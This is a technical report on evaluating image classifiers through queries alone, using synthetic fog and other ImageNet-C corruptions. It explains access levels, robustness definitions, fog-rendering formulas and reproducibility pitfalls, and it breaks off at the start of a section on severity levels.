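# Testing image classifiers without access to their internals, using synthetic fog and other distortions

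## What the test measures and what access it needs

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "teapot", "gazelle" or "lighthouse". To test how a classifier handles fog, an evaluator can send it a photograph of a lighthouse twice, once unaltered and once with fog added by a program. A person would still see a lighthouse in the foggy version. If the classifier returns "lighthouse" for the clean picture and "water tower" for the foggy one, the fog changed the answer, since the two pictures differ in nothing else. This assumes that the classifier always gives the same answer for the same picture, which is easy to check. If both answers are right, the classifier withstood this fog on this photograph. If the classifier got the clean picture wrong, the pair is nearly useless as evidence about fog.

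One pair of clean and foggy photographs proves very little, so the evaluator repeats the comparison over a test set, a collection of labelled images that the developer did not use for training. Top-1 accuracy is the share of those images for which the classifier's first choice is the correct class. Suppose the classifier gets 800 of 1,000 clean photographs right, and 570 of the same photographs with fog added. Clean accuracy is then 80%, degraded accuracy is 57%, and the accuracy gap is 23 percentage points.

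A classifier can lose accuracy on distorted images that people still recognize because those images differ from the ones it learned from. Its training examples are drawn from a training distribution, perhaps sharp daylight photographs from the web. Distribution shift means that the images it is given in use differ from that distribution. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) classes fog and similar distortions as covariate shift, in which the look of the images changes but the correct label for each stays the same. The survey also notes that each distorted image has an exact clean counterpart, unlike the images in tests that use pictures of a different style or origin. A folder of real foggy photographs would also differ from a folder of clear ones in place, season and subject, so the evaluator could not tell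 which difference had reduced accuracy.

The procedure works on commercial services whose workings are secret. Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, used only the public demonstration page of Google's image-labelling service. They added impulse noise, which sets a randomly chosen share of an image's colour values to the minimum or maximum. At 10% noise, the service changed its top label for one photograph from "Teapot" to "Biology". They tested 100 photographs, raising the noise in steps of five percentage points until all of a photograph's labels changed. This took 14.25% noise on average, and no photograph needed more than 35%. The model behind the service has presumably changed since the experiment in April 2017, so the experiment is now useful as a demonstration of the method.

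### What comes back from a query

How much an evaluator can learn from a pair of images depends on how much the classifier returns. Most classifiers compute a confidence score for every class, then return all of the scores, some of them, or only the highest-scoring class.

| What the evaluator gets | What a fog test can measure with it |
|---|---|
| Top label only | Clean accuracy, degraded accuracy, the gap, and how often fog changes the answer |
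| Top few labels with scores | Also whether the right class is still near the top, and how far its score has fallen |
| Scores for all classes | Also the score of the right class on every image, however low it ranks |
| Full weights | Also the response to small changes tailored to this model, and some evidence about why it fails |

*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) notes that the top label is the least that any model open to queries can return. When the classifier sits inside a larger system, the evaluator may not see even that label directly, only what the system does, such as whether a gate opens. Such limited access is no great handicap for the basic fog test, because measuring accuracy requires only labels.

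Scores show how close the classifier came to a mistake or, if it made one, how far off it was. For one photograph in Hosseini and colleagues' paper, the service returned "Mammal" at 92% and "Gazelle" at 91%, followed by six more animal terms. With 10% noise, it returned only "Ecosystem" at 84%, "Leaf", "Forest" and "Flower". An evaluator who saw only the top label would know that "Mammal" had changed to "Ecosystem", but not that every animal term had disappeared or that the service had given an irrelevant label a high score.

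Commercial services mostly offer this second level. Google Cloud returns ten labels by default, each with a score between 0 and 1. Amazon's equivalent, according to the AWS reference page *DetectLabels*, returns up to 1,000 labels but by default omits any with a confidence under 55%. Fog tends to lower scores, so a correct label that falls from 60% to 50% disappears from the response. An evaluator who has not lowered the cut-off cannot distinguish it from one that fell to 2%.

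An evaluator with the full weights can compute gradients, meaning how much each output would change if a given pixel changed slightly, and can inspect what happens between input and output. The weights do not include the training data, so the evaluator may still not know whether the developer trained the classifier on fog. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) puts data, documentation and the developer's internal findings in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access.

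Casper and colleagues count access to a model's probabilities as "grey-box", between black-box and "white-box" access to everything inside. This report uses "black-box" for the first two rows of the table, because when an image service prints a score beside each label, the score is part of the output.

Buyers and auditors seldom get more access than those two rows describe, partly because a longer answer would be of little use to most customers. *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, observes that services return a few classes to save network traffic, and that Google's labels come from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so a full list of scores would hardly help an ordinary customer. Providers also want to protect their classifiers, since an outsider can train a copy of a classifier on its answers. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*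 (2019) mentions restricting what a query returns as one proposed defence.

Auditors also face legal limits on access. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, list trade secrets, personal data and security as the usual grounds for these limits, and note that California's privacy law exempts trade secrets from its risk assessments. Some outside auditors test a product without telling the company, so they have only the access the public has. A survey of practitioners in *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) gives a rough idea of how common different levels of access are: 32.8% allowed test queries with visible outputs, 25.1% allowed no access, and 1.8% allowed full access.

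Black-box access, the lowest level, is enough for the narrow question of how often a classifier is right in a specified fog, because queries sample its behaviour directly. Cen and Alur compare this access to crash-testing a car, and access to the model's weights to inspecting every component as well. They argue that auditors should get black-box access at minimum, partly because the results concern the actual system on sale, and partly because the same test works unchanged on any model that takes the same inputs. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, by pointing to everything such tests miss. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Cen and Alur also say that black-box access is not always sufficient.

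### Average case and worst case

"Robust" has two meanings in this literature, and a classifier can be robust in one of them and fragile in the other. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, gave the definition on which fog tests rest. Let *f* be the classifier, *D* the distribution that supplies images *x* with correct labels *y*, and *C* a set of distortions, each of them a function *c* that turns an image *x* into a distorted image *c*(*x*). Corruption robustness is then

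$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\,\big].$$

The inner part is the probability that the classifier labels an image correctly after one distortion. For fog, this is its accuracy on fogged images. The outer part averages that probability over all the distortions in *C*, weighting each by approximately how often it occurs in the real world. Wang and colleagues restate the definition with the added condition that the training distribution contains none of the distortions in *C*. An evaluator who can only send queries cannot verify this and must rely on what the developer says.

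Adversarial robustness replaces the average with a minimum. In the form that Hendrycks and Dietterich quote, it is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big),$$

where δ is a change to the pixel values and *b* is a small budget that caps its size. An adversary picks δ to do the most damage to this one classifier. (Taken literally, the formula applies a single δ to every image. Attackers normally choose a new one for each image, which is harsher, and the figures below assume that.)

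Two invented classifiers show how far apart the measures can lie:

| Classifier | Average accuracy over fog, blur and noise | Accuracy under the worst small change |
|---|---|---|
| A | (80 + 75 + 85) / 3 = 80% | 2% |
| B | (50 + 45 + 55) / 3 = 50% | 45% |

Classifier A's behavior is not unusual. Suppose each photograph has 1,000 possible small changes and exactly one produces a wrong label. A random change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an error, but an adversary who can search for the bad change causes one every time. Classifier B fails in the opposite way, because fog changes nearly every pixel, often by a lot, and far exceeds any budget *b* small enough to keep a change unnoticeable.

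Resistance to deliberate attacks and resistance to ordinary disturbances are somewhat related. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence against deliberate attacks. Attackers had already found a way around it, but it still made a classifier's predictions substantially steadier under ordinary disturbances.

The distinction between an average and a minimum also determines what an evaluator can do without the weights. A random sample of a thousand foggy images is enough to estimate average accuracy in that fog to within about three percentage points, whatever the classifier's internals. Finding the minimum requires a search, which works much better with gradients. *Attacking and Defending Machine Learning Applications of Public Cloud* (2020) similarly distinguishes between tests with fog, rain, blur and the like, which need only queries, and the standard attacks, which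 use the model's gradients. According to Casper and colleagues, many black-box attacks work by attacking another model whose weights are available and trying the result on the target, or by estimating gradients from a large number of queries. A successful attack of this kind proves a weakness, but after a failed one the evaluator cannot rule out that a stronger search would succeed.

### The list of distortions is part of the result

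Corruption robustness is an average over *C*, so a classifier's score depends on which corruptions *C* contains and how they are weighted. Suppose *C* contains only fog and noise. Classifier X scores 50% in fog and 90% in noise, while classifier Y scores 75% and 60%. With equal weights, X averages 70% and Y averages 67.5%. If the same classifiers are used at a harbour where 90% of the corrupted images are foggy and the rest are noisy, X's average drops to 54% and Y's rises to 73.5%. A buyer who chose X for the harbour because of its higher published average would have the less accurate classifier for those images.

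Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition weights each distortion by how often it occurs in the real world, but their benchmark, ImageNet-C, does not try to estimate those frequencies. It averages over 15 types of distortion and counts each equally, so fog makes up one fifteenth of the final score. Equal weighting is sensible for comparing research models, but there is no reason to expect it to match the conditions a particular camera encounters. Wang and colleagues add that the 15 types do not cover all real-world variation, which is why other researchers have built supplementary sets. A buyer who cares about fog should look at the fog score alone, and someone who needs one number for a particular site should work out the weights for that site.

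The definition also excludes clean images. If fog affects 5% of the pictures a camera takes, a classifier with 80% clean accuracy and 57% degraded accuracy will be right on about 79% of them overall. The 23-point gap barely changes overall accuracy, but it still matters if the foggy days are the ones on which errors do damage.

The test can be run without labels by taking the classifier's answer on each clean image as the reference and counting how often the distorted version produces a different one. In *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) did this for face detection, the task of locating faces in a picture. They applied the 15 ImageNet-C distortions at five strengths to 66,662 photographs and ran the resulting five million images through the commercial services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, together with three academic models, for about $17,500.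 This comparison isolates the effect of the distortion, but it measures consistency rather than correctness, so a classifier that gave every picture the same label would get a perfect score.

### Failures without causes

Dooley and colleagues say they did not examine cause and effect. In any test of this kind, different causes can produce the same answers. When the lighthouse became a water tower, the fog may have lowered the contrast below what the classifier needs, or hidden the sea in the background if the classifier relied on it. The swirls of the artificial fog might also resemble a texture that the classifier associates with another class. The error might even come from outside the classifier, if the service runs a filter over incoming images first. Casper and colleagues point out that a black-box tester cannot study such a filter separately from the model behind it.

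An evaluator can narrow down the possible causes of an error by sending further variants, such as a picture with reduced contrast and no cloud. Hosseini and colleagues similarly smoothed their noisy images with a standard noise filter before sending them. The service then returned most of the original labels, including "Gazelle" at 91%. So enough of the picture had survived the noise for the service to label it correctly, and users could apply the filter themselves without any help from Google. The researchers still did not know what inside the model made it so sensitive to scattered bright and dark dots. Casper and colleagues warn that explanations built from altered inputs often mislead, because they do not reliably separate the features that cause an answer from those that merely accompany it.

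## How synthetic fog is added to an image

When the classifier labelled the foggy lighthouse a water tower, the cause might have been lost contrast or the swirls of the artificial cloud. ImageNet-C's program controls these two effects with separate numbers. It lays a random cloud over the photograph regardless of what the photograph shows. The main alternative uses a formula from atmospheric optics and needs the distance to everything in the picture. In the formulas below, pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and each formula applies to all three colour channels.

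### Drawing a random cloud

ImageNet-C generates its cloud with the diamond-square algorithm, a 1982 method that graphics programmers use to create random landscapes. The algorithm starts from a single value and repeatedly fills in the points halfway between those it already has. Each new point gets the average of its four nearest known neighbours plus a random amount, positive or negative. The random amounts shrink each round, so early rounds produce broad banks of cloud and later rounds add detail.

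A 4 × 4 grid takes two rounds to fill. In the ImageNet-C code, the grid wraps around, so the right column is next to the left and the bottom row is next to the top. Suppose the random amounts lie between −16 and 16 in the first round and between −4 and 4 in the second.

1. The top-left cell starts at 0.
2. The square step fills the centre of the grid with the average of the four corners around it. Because of the wrapping, all four corners are the top-left cell, so the average is 0. A random amount of +12 makes the centre 12.
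3. The diamond step fills the points halfway between corners. The one in the top row has 0 on its left and right and 12 above and below, which averages 6, and a random −2 makes it 4. The one in the left column also averages 6, and a random +2 makes it 8.
4. The second square step uses 0, 4, 8 and 12 as the corners of four smaller squares. On so small a grid each square has the same four corners, with an average of 6. Random amounts of +1, −2, +3 and 0 give centres of 7, 4, 9 and 6.
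5. The second diamond step fills the remaining eight cells. The second cell of the top row, for example, has 0 on its left, 4 on its right, 7 below and (by wrapping) 9 above. The average is 5, and a random +1 makes it 6.

The grid after each round looks like this:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&\cdot&4&\cdot\\ \cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot\\ 8&\cdot&12&\cdot\\ \cdot&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0&6&4&3\\5&7&8&4\\8&10&12&9\\5&9&7&6\end{pmatrix}$$

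Finally, the program subtracts the smallest value from every cell and divides each result by the largest result, so the values range from 0 to 1. Here the 12 becomes 1, the brightest point, and a 6 becomes 0.5. A full-size cloud of 256 × 256 cells takes eight rounds. Hendrycks and Dietterich generated a new cloud for every photograph to imitate the variety of real fog.

### Adding the cloud to the photograph

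Let *x* be the value of a clear pixel, *m* the cloud's value at that point, *s* the strength setting and *M* the brightest value anywhere in the photograph. The foggy pixel is then

$$(x + s\,m)\cdot\frac{M}{M+s}.$$

Adding the fog pushes many pixels past white, and multiplying by the fraction brings them back into range. In a photograph that contains some pure white, *M* = 1. If two of its pixels have values of 0.2 and 0.8, and the cloud's value is 0.5 at both, a strength of 1.5 changes them to 0.38 and 0.62. This reduces the difference between them from 0.6 to 0.24.

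The strength and decay constants below come from yamle, a machine-learning library that includes an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C source code. The last two columns are calculated from these constants.

| Severity | Strength | Decay | Contrast left between nearby pixels (*M* = 1) | Factor by which random amounts shrink each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 40% | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 33% | 4 |
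| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 29% | 2.9 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 29% | 2.25 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.4 | 25% | 2 |

The fog's strength controls how much of the original picture survives. Fog also pulls the picture's brightness towards that of the cloud, which averages about 0.5, a mid-grey. A dim street therefore gets lighter, but a snowfield with an average brightness of 0.8 darkens to about 0.62 at severity 1. ImageNet-C's fog has dark patches as well as white ones because, where the cloud's value is 0, the program adds nothing but still scales the pixel down, in this case from 0.8 to 0.32.

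Decay controls the cloud's texture but doesn't affect how much of the photograph's own contrast survives. At a decay of 2, the random amounts in the eighth round are about 1/16,000 of their original size, and the cloud is smooth. At 1.4, they are about 1/110 of their original size, which is enough to make the cloud look mottled. Severities 3 and 4 have the same strength and differ only in texture. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that the accuracy of the classifier Inception v3 fell by 1.4 percentage points between severities 3 and 4, and by 7.1 between 4 and 5.

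The effect of a severity level also depends on *M*, the value of the photograph's brightest pixel. If the brightest pixel in a night scene is 0.5, severity 1 leaves 25% of the contrast, as much as severity 5 leaves in a photograph containing pure white. One lit window would raise *M* and weaken the fog across the whole picture.

### Fog that thickens with distance

Real fog consists of droplets that scatter light. Some of the light travelling from an object to the camera gets scattered out of the way, and some daylight from elsewhere gets scattered into the camera. This added light is called airlight, and it makes distant things fade towards white or grey. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, used the standard formula for both effects to add fog to Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs:

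$$\text{foggy pixel} = t\,x + (1-t)\,A, \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}.$$

*A* is the airlight, *d* is the object's distance from the camera in metres, and β is the density of the fog. The transmission *t* is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera.

In a fog with β = 0.05 per metre and an airlight of 1.0, suppose the same two pixels of 0.2 and 0.8 both show things 10 metres away. Then *t* is e^−0.5, or about 0.61, so the pixels become 0.51 and 0.88, and their contrast falls from 0.6 to 0.36. At 50 metres, *t* is about 0.08, the pixels become 0.93 and 0.98, and their contrast is 0.05. In an ordinary image with 256 brightness levels, the difference between them has fallen from 153 levels to about 13. When two pixels are at the same distance, the airlight adds the same amount to both, so their contrast is multiplied by *t*.

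An evaluator can convert β into the visibility figures that weather services use. Sakaridis and colleagues define meteorological visibility as the greatest distance at which *t* is at least 0.05. That distance is 2.996/β, so the fog in the example has a visibility of about 60 metres. Fog is defined as visibility below one kilometre, or β above about 0.003. Sakaridis and colleagues made five versions of their foggy street scenes, with β from 0.005 to 0.06 and visibility from about 600 metres down to 50. An ImageNet-C severity level cannot be converted to metres in this way.

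The figure in metres is only approximate, because the formula describes physical light, while cameras store pixel values after gamma correction, a curve that gives dark tones more of the available brightness levels. *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (Ding, Mota and colleagues, 2025) points out that almost all work on estimating or removing fog ignores this and applies the formula directly to pixel values. The worked example above did the same. With a typical gamma of 2.2, converting the two pixels to light, adding the fog and converting back leaves a contrast of 0.22 at 10 metres instead of 0.36. For this pair, applying the formula directly makes a 60-metre fog look considerably milder than it should.

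The two methods are mathematically closer than they appear. With *M* = 1, the ImageNet-C formula rearranges into *t* *x* + (1 − *t*) *m*, where *t* = 1/(1 + *s*). This is the optical formula with one transmission for the whole picture, as if everything in it were equally far away, and an airlight that varies randomly between black and white.

In optical fog with a visibility of 60 metres, a dog three metres from the camera keeps 86% of its contrast, while the hills behind it vanish. ImageNet-C's mildest fog leaves both with 40% of their contrast. Optical fog would reduce the dog's contrast that much only if visibility fell to about 10 metres. A classifier that fails on ImageNet-C's fog may therefore still recognise close subjects in real fog. A classifier that relies on the background could do well on ImageNet-C's fog but fail in real fog, because optical fog can remove the hills almost entirely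 and ImageNet-C's fog never does.

### Getting the distances

ImageNet-C's method works on any photograph, but the optical method needs a distance for every pixel, which few image collections include. Cityscapes has pictures from two cameras mounted side by side. An object's shift between the two views indicates its depth, but the resulting depth maps have large holes and serious errors. Sakaridis and colleagues discarded depths where the two views differed in colour, then divided each picture into about 2,000 small patches. They fitted a flat surface to each patch that had enough reliable depths. For each remaining patch, they used the surface from another patch, preferably one nearby and similar in colour. Finally, they smoothed the transmission without blurring it across object outlines.

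Errors in the depth map cause errors in the fog. Suppose a pedestrian stands 10 metres away in front of a wall 50 metres away, and the depth map extends the pedestrian's outline a few pixels into the wall. In the example fog, that strip of wall keeps 61% of its contrast instead of 8%, giving the pedestrian a clear halo that real fog would not produce. The halo might help or confuse a classifier, and the classifier's accuracy score would not show which.

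Later work reduced these artefacts. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data for Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding* (2019) describes a pipeline that uses the outlines of labelled objects, which generally keeps edges cleaner where near objects meet far ones. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) starts from computer-generated streets, for which the software provides the exact depth of every point. Judged by eye, the fog is far more realistic than in the original foggy Cityscapes images. However, the evaluator is then testing the classifier on computer graphics, which may lower its accuracy even without fog.

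The same paper notes that it is easy to put the wrong distance into the formula. Depth maps usually give the distance measured straight ahead from the plane of the camera's sensor, but the formula needs the length of the path the light travels. The two are equal in the middle of the picture and differ more towards its edges. For something 30 degrees off to the side, a depth of 20 metres means a path of 23 metres, and *t* in the example fog falls from 0.37 to 0.32. Using depth without converting it therefore makes the fog slightly too thin around the edges.

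When only a single photograph is available, a model can estimate the depth of the scene. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) used MiDaS to do this for ImageNet photographs before adding fog. MiDaS estimates which parts of the scene are nearer, but not their distances in metres. The fog will therefore thicken towards the background, but the evaluator cannot state its visibility unless a known distance in the picture fixes the scale.

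The optical method also needs a value for the airlight, which programs usually estimate from the sky. Sakaridis and colleagues found that their estimate sometimes came from a pixel outside the sky, and that some pictures showed no sky. Sunny scenes also gave poor results, because sharp shadows remained visible under the fog. Only 550 of their 3,475 carefully labelled street scenes had both an overcast sky and an airlight value taken from it.

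For a general collection of photographs, ImageNet-C's method is more practical, and its results can be compared with published ones. The optical method suits a fixed outdoor camera, such as one overlooking a harbour, because the evaluator can measure most of the distances once and choose β to match local visibility records.

### What both formulas leave out

Both formulas model changes to the light between the scene and the lens, but not what happens at the lens or behind it. Water on the equipment can degrade the image more than the fog itself. Ding and colleagues describe a moving sequence in the driving dataset RADIATE in which water on the camera casing blocks much of the view throughout.

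Both formulas also mishandle lights. Sakaridis and colleagues note that using a single airlight value for the whole picture is generally valid only by day. At night, droplets around a street lamp scatter its light into a glow, and headlights illuminate the fog directly in front of a car. Applying either formula to a night photograph just covers the scene in grey haze and dims the lamps.

Sensor noise, the random speckle that a camera adds to every picture, makes real fog harder for a classifier than synthetic fog. A fog program reduces the contrast of the whole clear photograph, including its speckle, whereas a camera in real fog adds new speckle to a picture that is already faint. A classifier that in effect stretches the contrast can therefore recover a fairly clean picture from a synthetic image, but it amplifies the speckle in a real one. An evaluator can correct for some of this by adding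 noise after the fog. Kar and colleagues include sensor noise in their test set, but as a separate distortion.

Simple versions of the optical formula also assume that fog is equally dense everywhere. Ding and colleagues drove through real fog and assumed uniform density only over short stretches, because fog often varies along a route. ImageNet-C's fog is uneven, but its patches don't depend on the scene.

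Two other methods avoid some of these problems. Researchers have filled test chambers with machine-made fog and photographed real objects in it, but Ding and colleagues object that such datasets contain only a few fixed scenes. A generative image model can also redraw a clear photograph as a foggy one, including the glow around lamps and the wet road. But the model may also alter the object, so the clean and foggy pictures would differ in more than the fog, and someone would have to check that each label still holds. A prompt for "dense fog" also does not set a specific visibility.

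### Different fog under the same name

Two evaluators can both report accuracy on "ImageNet-C fog, severity 3" after using noticeably different images, partly because fog strength can depend on image size. The yamle code uses separate fog strengths for small images, from 0.4 to 2 at 64 pixels and from 0.2 to 1.5 at 32 pixels or below. Severity 5 on a 32-pixel image therefore has the same strength as severity 1 on a full-size photograph. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), an early version of the ImageNet-C paper, warns that results on 32-pixel images do not predict robustness on larger ones.

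Shrinking an image after adding the fog also causes problems, because it averages away the fog's fine texture. *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023) uses the ready-made 64-pixel edition instead of shrinking the full-size images, citing the risk of altering the distortions. A commercial service may resize every image it receives, so an evaluator who submits large foggy photographs may not know that they have been shrunk.

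The diamond-square code also requires a grid whose side is a power of two. The yamle version makes the grid exactly as large as the image, so it fails with an error on a 224-pixel image, a very common size for classifiers. The usual fix is to generate a larger cloud and crop it. A 224-pixel image takes up most of the width of a 256-cell cloud, but a 299-pixel image needs a 512-cell cloud and covers only 58% of its width. The banks of cloud then look larger in the picture, and the crop may miss the brightest or darkest part.

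File format can change a result even when the fog code is the same. Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files, but many researchers run the code themselves and pass the images straight to the classifier. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* compares the two using Inception v3:

| Fog severity | Accuracy, fog added during the test | Accuracy, released JPEG files |
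|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.3% | 61.3% |
| 2 | 63.8% | 56.5% |
| 3 | 59.5% | 51.2% |
| 4 | 58.1% | 50.1% |
| 5 | 51.0% | 42.9% |

In most rows, the difference of six to eight points is larger than the effect of moving up a severity level. It can also change which classifier looks better. A second Inception v3, trained on noisy images, did worse than the ordinary one at every severity when the researchers added the fog during the test, but slightly better at severities 1 to 3 on the JPEG files. The paper attributes the lower scores to compression artefacts. Image size may also have contributed, since Inception v3 normally takes 299-pixel images and those in the standard release are 224 pixels.

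*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) lists fog "in memory" and fog "on disk" as separate distortions, and *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) reports sometimes significant discrepancies between the in-memory and on-disk versions of ImageNet-C.

The random seed, the number that determines which cloud the program draws, matters most in small tests. The effects of easier and harder clouds nearly cancel out over 50,000 photographs but may not over 100, and a classifier's answer for a single photograph can change from right to wrong when the program runs again. By default, the image library imgaug leaves the seed unset and draws the severity from a range of 1 to 5, so an evaluator who specifies nothing gets a mixture of severities. Saving the foggy images and sending the same files to every classifier removes this variation.

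Software packages also differ in how much of the original code they keep. According to its PyPI page, *imagecorruptions imaug* extends Hendrycks's functions to greyscale images and to images of any size or shape. Kornia, another image library, has its own diamond-square function, whose default roughness of 0.5 halves the random amounts each round. ImageNet-C's decay of 2 quarters them, because its code multiplies by the shrinking number twice. Using Kornia's default to reproduce severity 1 would therefore give a cloud about as rough as the one at severity 5.

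## Choosing the distortions and how strong to make them

After choosing a way to render fog, an evaluator still has to decide how thick to make it. Other distortions are usually worth testing too, because a fog score of 57% is easier to interpret beside a score for noise or blur, and because real fog often comes with poor light and a wet lens.

### The ImageNet-C list

Hendrycks and Dietterich chose 15 distortions for ImageNet-C, in four groups. They name a real-world cause for nearly all of them.

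| Group | Distortions and their causes |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian (low light), shot (light arrives in discrete units), impulse (bit errors) |
| Blur | Defocus (lens out of focus), frosted glass (a frosted window), motion (a moving camera), zoom (a camera rushing towards an object) |
| Weather | Snow, frost (ice crystals on a lens or window), fog, brightness (changing daylight) |
| Digital | Contrast (lighting and the object's colour), elastic stretching of small regions (no cause given), pixelation (enlarging a small image), JPEG compression |

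The list of distortions was meant to be varied enough that a better score on it would indicate a generally sturdier classifier. Fixing the list also stops researchers from reporting only the distortions that suit their own model. Each of the 15 distortions has five severity levels, from barely noticeable to extreme, because real distortions vary in strength. Applying the resulting 75 test conditions to all 50,000 ImageNet validation images produces 3.75 million pictures.

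Hendrycks and Dietterich added four more distortions, one per group, so that developers can tune a model on these and save the 15 for the final test. The four are speckle noise, which is stronger on bright pixels; Gaussian blur; spatter, which imitates rain or mud on the lens; and a change in colour saturation. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 and ask anyone who does to say so. They allow training with cropping, mirroring and other distortions such as uniform noise.

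The rule exists because a classifier can learn to handle a distortion without becoming more robust in general. *MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) applied 15 distortions to small greyscale images of handwritten digits. A simple network averaged 91.2% accuracy on the distorted images. Training it further on the distortion being tested raised this to about 99%, but training it on 30 other distortions raised it only to 92.6%. Fog was an exception, with accuracy rising from 91.7% to 96.6% after training on the other 30, perhaps because those included changes in contrast and brightness.

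### Cutting 31 candidates to 15

Mu and Gilmer began with 31 candidate distortions and chose among them by four principles. Non-triviality means that a distortion lowers the accuracy of various models. Semantic invariance means that a person would still give the distorted image its original label. Realism means that the distortion could plausibly occur when a model is in use, and breadth means that the list covers many kinds of failure without near-duplicates.

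To find near-duplicates, they compared the candidates by eye and trained networks on many combinations of them, looking for groups on which the networks performed very similarly. The final list includes motion blur and frosted-glass blur, but not Gaussian, defocus or zoom blur. ImageNet-C allows more overlap, with three noise distortions and four blurs, so those two groups make up nearly half of an equally weighted score.

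Comparing distortions by eye is not enough, because those that affect people equally can affect classifiers differently. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, found that four kinds of noise affected people's accuracy almost identically, as did five kinds of blur. Classifiers, however, performed better under heavy uniform noise than under heavy Gaussian noise. An evaluator without access to the model's training can look for redundant distortions by testing the candidates on several public classifiers. If two distortions reduce every classifier's accuracy by about the same amount, the evaluator can drop one.

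Whether a distortion is non-trivial also depends on the classifier. Fog lowered the accuracy of Mu and Gilmer's simple network by less than eight points, but a capsule network, a different design with slightly higher clean accuracy, scored 16.3% in the same fog. The non-triviality principle suits a research benchmark better than a purchasing decision. Mu and Gilmer tuned each distortion until it exposed weaknesses, so their scores don't estimate how often a model would fail in ordinary weather. A buyer should keep rain on the list even if the classifier copes with it easily, because that result is useful too.

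Whether a distortion is realistic is largely a matter of judgement. Mu and Gilmer's final list includes a filter that replaces each digit with its outlines. They class it as a physical modification, although a camera seems unlikely to produce this effect.

### When the fog hides the object

Semantic invariance is the hardest principle to satisfy, because a distortion strong enough to make a test demanding can also hide the object being classified. Suppose fog completely hides the object in 100 of 1,000 images, and a classifier gets 540 right, all among the other 900. Its degraded accuracy is 54% overall, but 60% on the images that still show the object. A harbour operator testing a ship classifier should care about the 100 hidden ships, because the camera is useless in such fog. But these errors are not a reason to buy a different classifier, and one that labelled the hidden ships correctly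 would have been guessing from the background.

A distortion can also make one class look like another. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) shows a small photograph of a dog losing contrast until only a silhouette remains, which looks like a black cat. In another example, noise closes the gaps in a handwritten 5 until it looks like an 8. Fog also lowers contrast, so it could have the same effect on the dog photograph. If the test still accepts only "dog", it penalizes a classifier for giving the answer a person would give.

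*SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) used ImageNet-C's distortions to test methods for editing a model's internal representation of an image. It left out severity 5, the strongest setting, because it often obscures the target object, which makes classification impractical. The paper supports this with sample pictures of fog, frost and Gaussian noise rather than a count of obscured objects.

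Their case is weaker for fog than for noise. Severity 5 leaves almost as much contrast as severity 4, and Inception v3 still labelled about half of the uncompressed severity 5 images correctly. With 1,000 classes, random guessing would explain almost none of these correct labels, so at least that many images must still have contained usable evidence of the class. An evaluator could keep severity 5 and report it separately, along with the share of images that people can still identify.

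That share has to come from human judgments. Mu and Gilmer looked through their images themselves and judged that most of the network's errors were on digits a person would find easy. This check is lenient, because someone who already knows the answer sees more in a degraded picture than a fresh viewer does. Islam and colleagues relabelled their images with a pool of classifiers, which shows how ambiguous the images are to machines but cannot establish that the original labels still apply.

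Shen and colleagues ran a much larger check, with 7,718 online participants and 14 distortions, though fog was not among them. Each participant saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise to cut short visual processing, and then chose one of 16 broad categories. Nobody saw the same photograph twice, in any version. The study collected about 70,000 answers on distorted images and 50,000 on clear ones.

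This design suits a comparison between people and machines, but it is too strict for checking labels. A viewer who can't identify an image after a fifth of a second might be able to after five seconds. The best classifiers in the study were also more accurate than people under very heavy Gaussian noise, so an image that people can't identify at a glance can still contain enough information for a correct answer.

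To check fog, an evaluator could show 200 foggy pictures to people who have not seen the clear versions, with no time limit and the option to answer "cannot tell". If they fail on ten, the estimated failure rate is 5%, give or take about three percentage points. The viewers should also label a separate set of clear pictures, because people make mistakes on those too. Most people cannot name the many dog breeds among ImageNet's classes even in clear pictures, so an ordinary viewer can confirm that a dog is still visible but cannot confirm that its breed is still recognizable, and fog may hide the details of the fur long before it hides the dog.

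### Why severity 3 has no fixed strength

Fog at severity 3 and noise at severity 3 share a number but not a difficulty. In ImageNet-C, the number is only a position in a list of settings that belongs to one distortion. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured how much each setting changes an image, using three standard measures:

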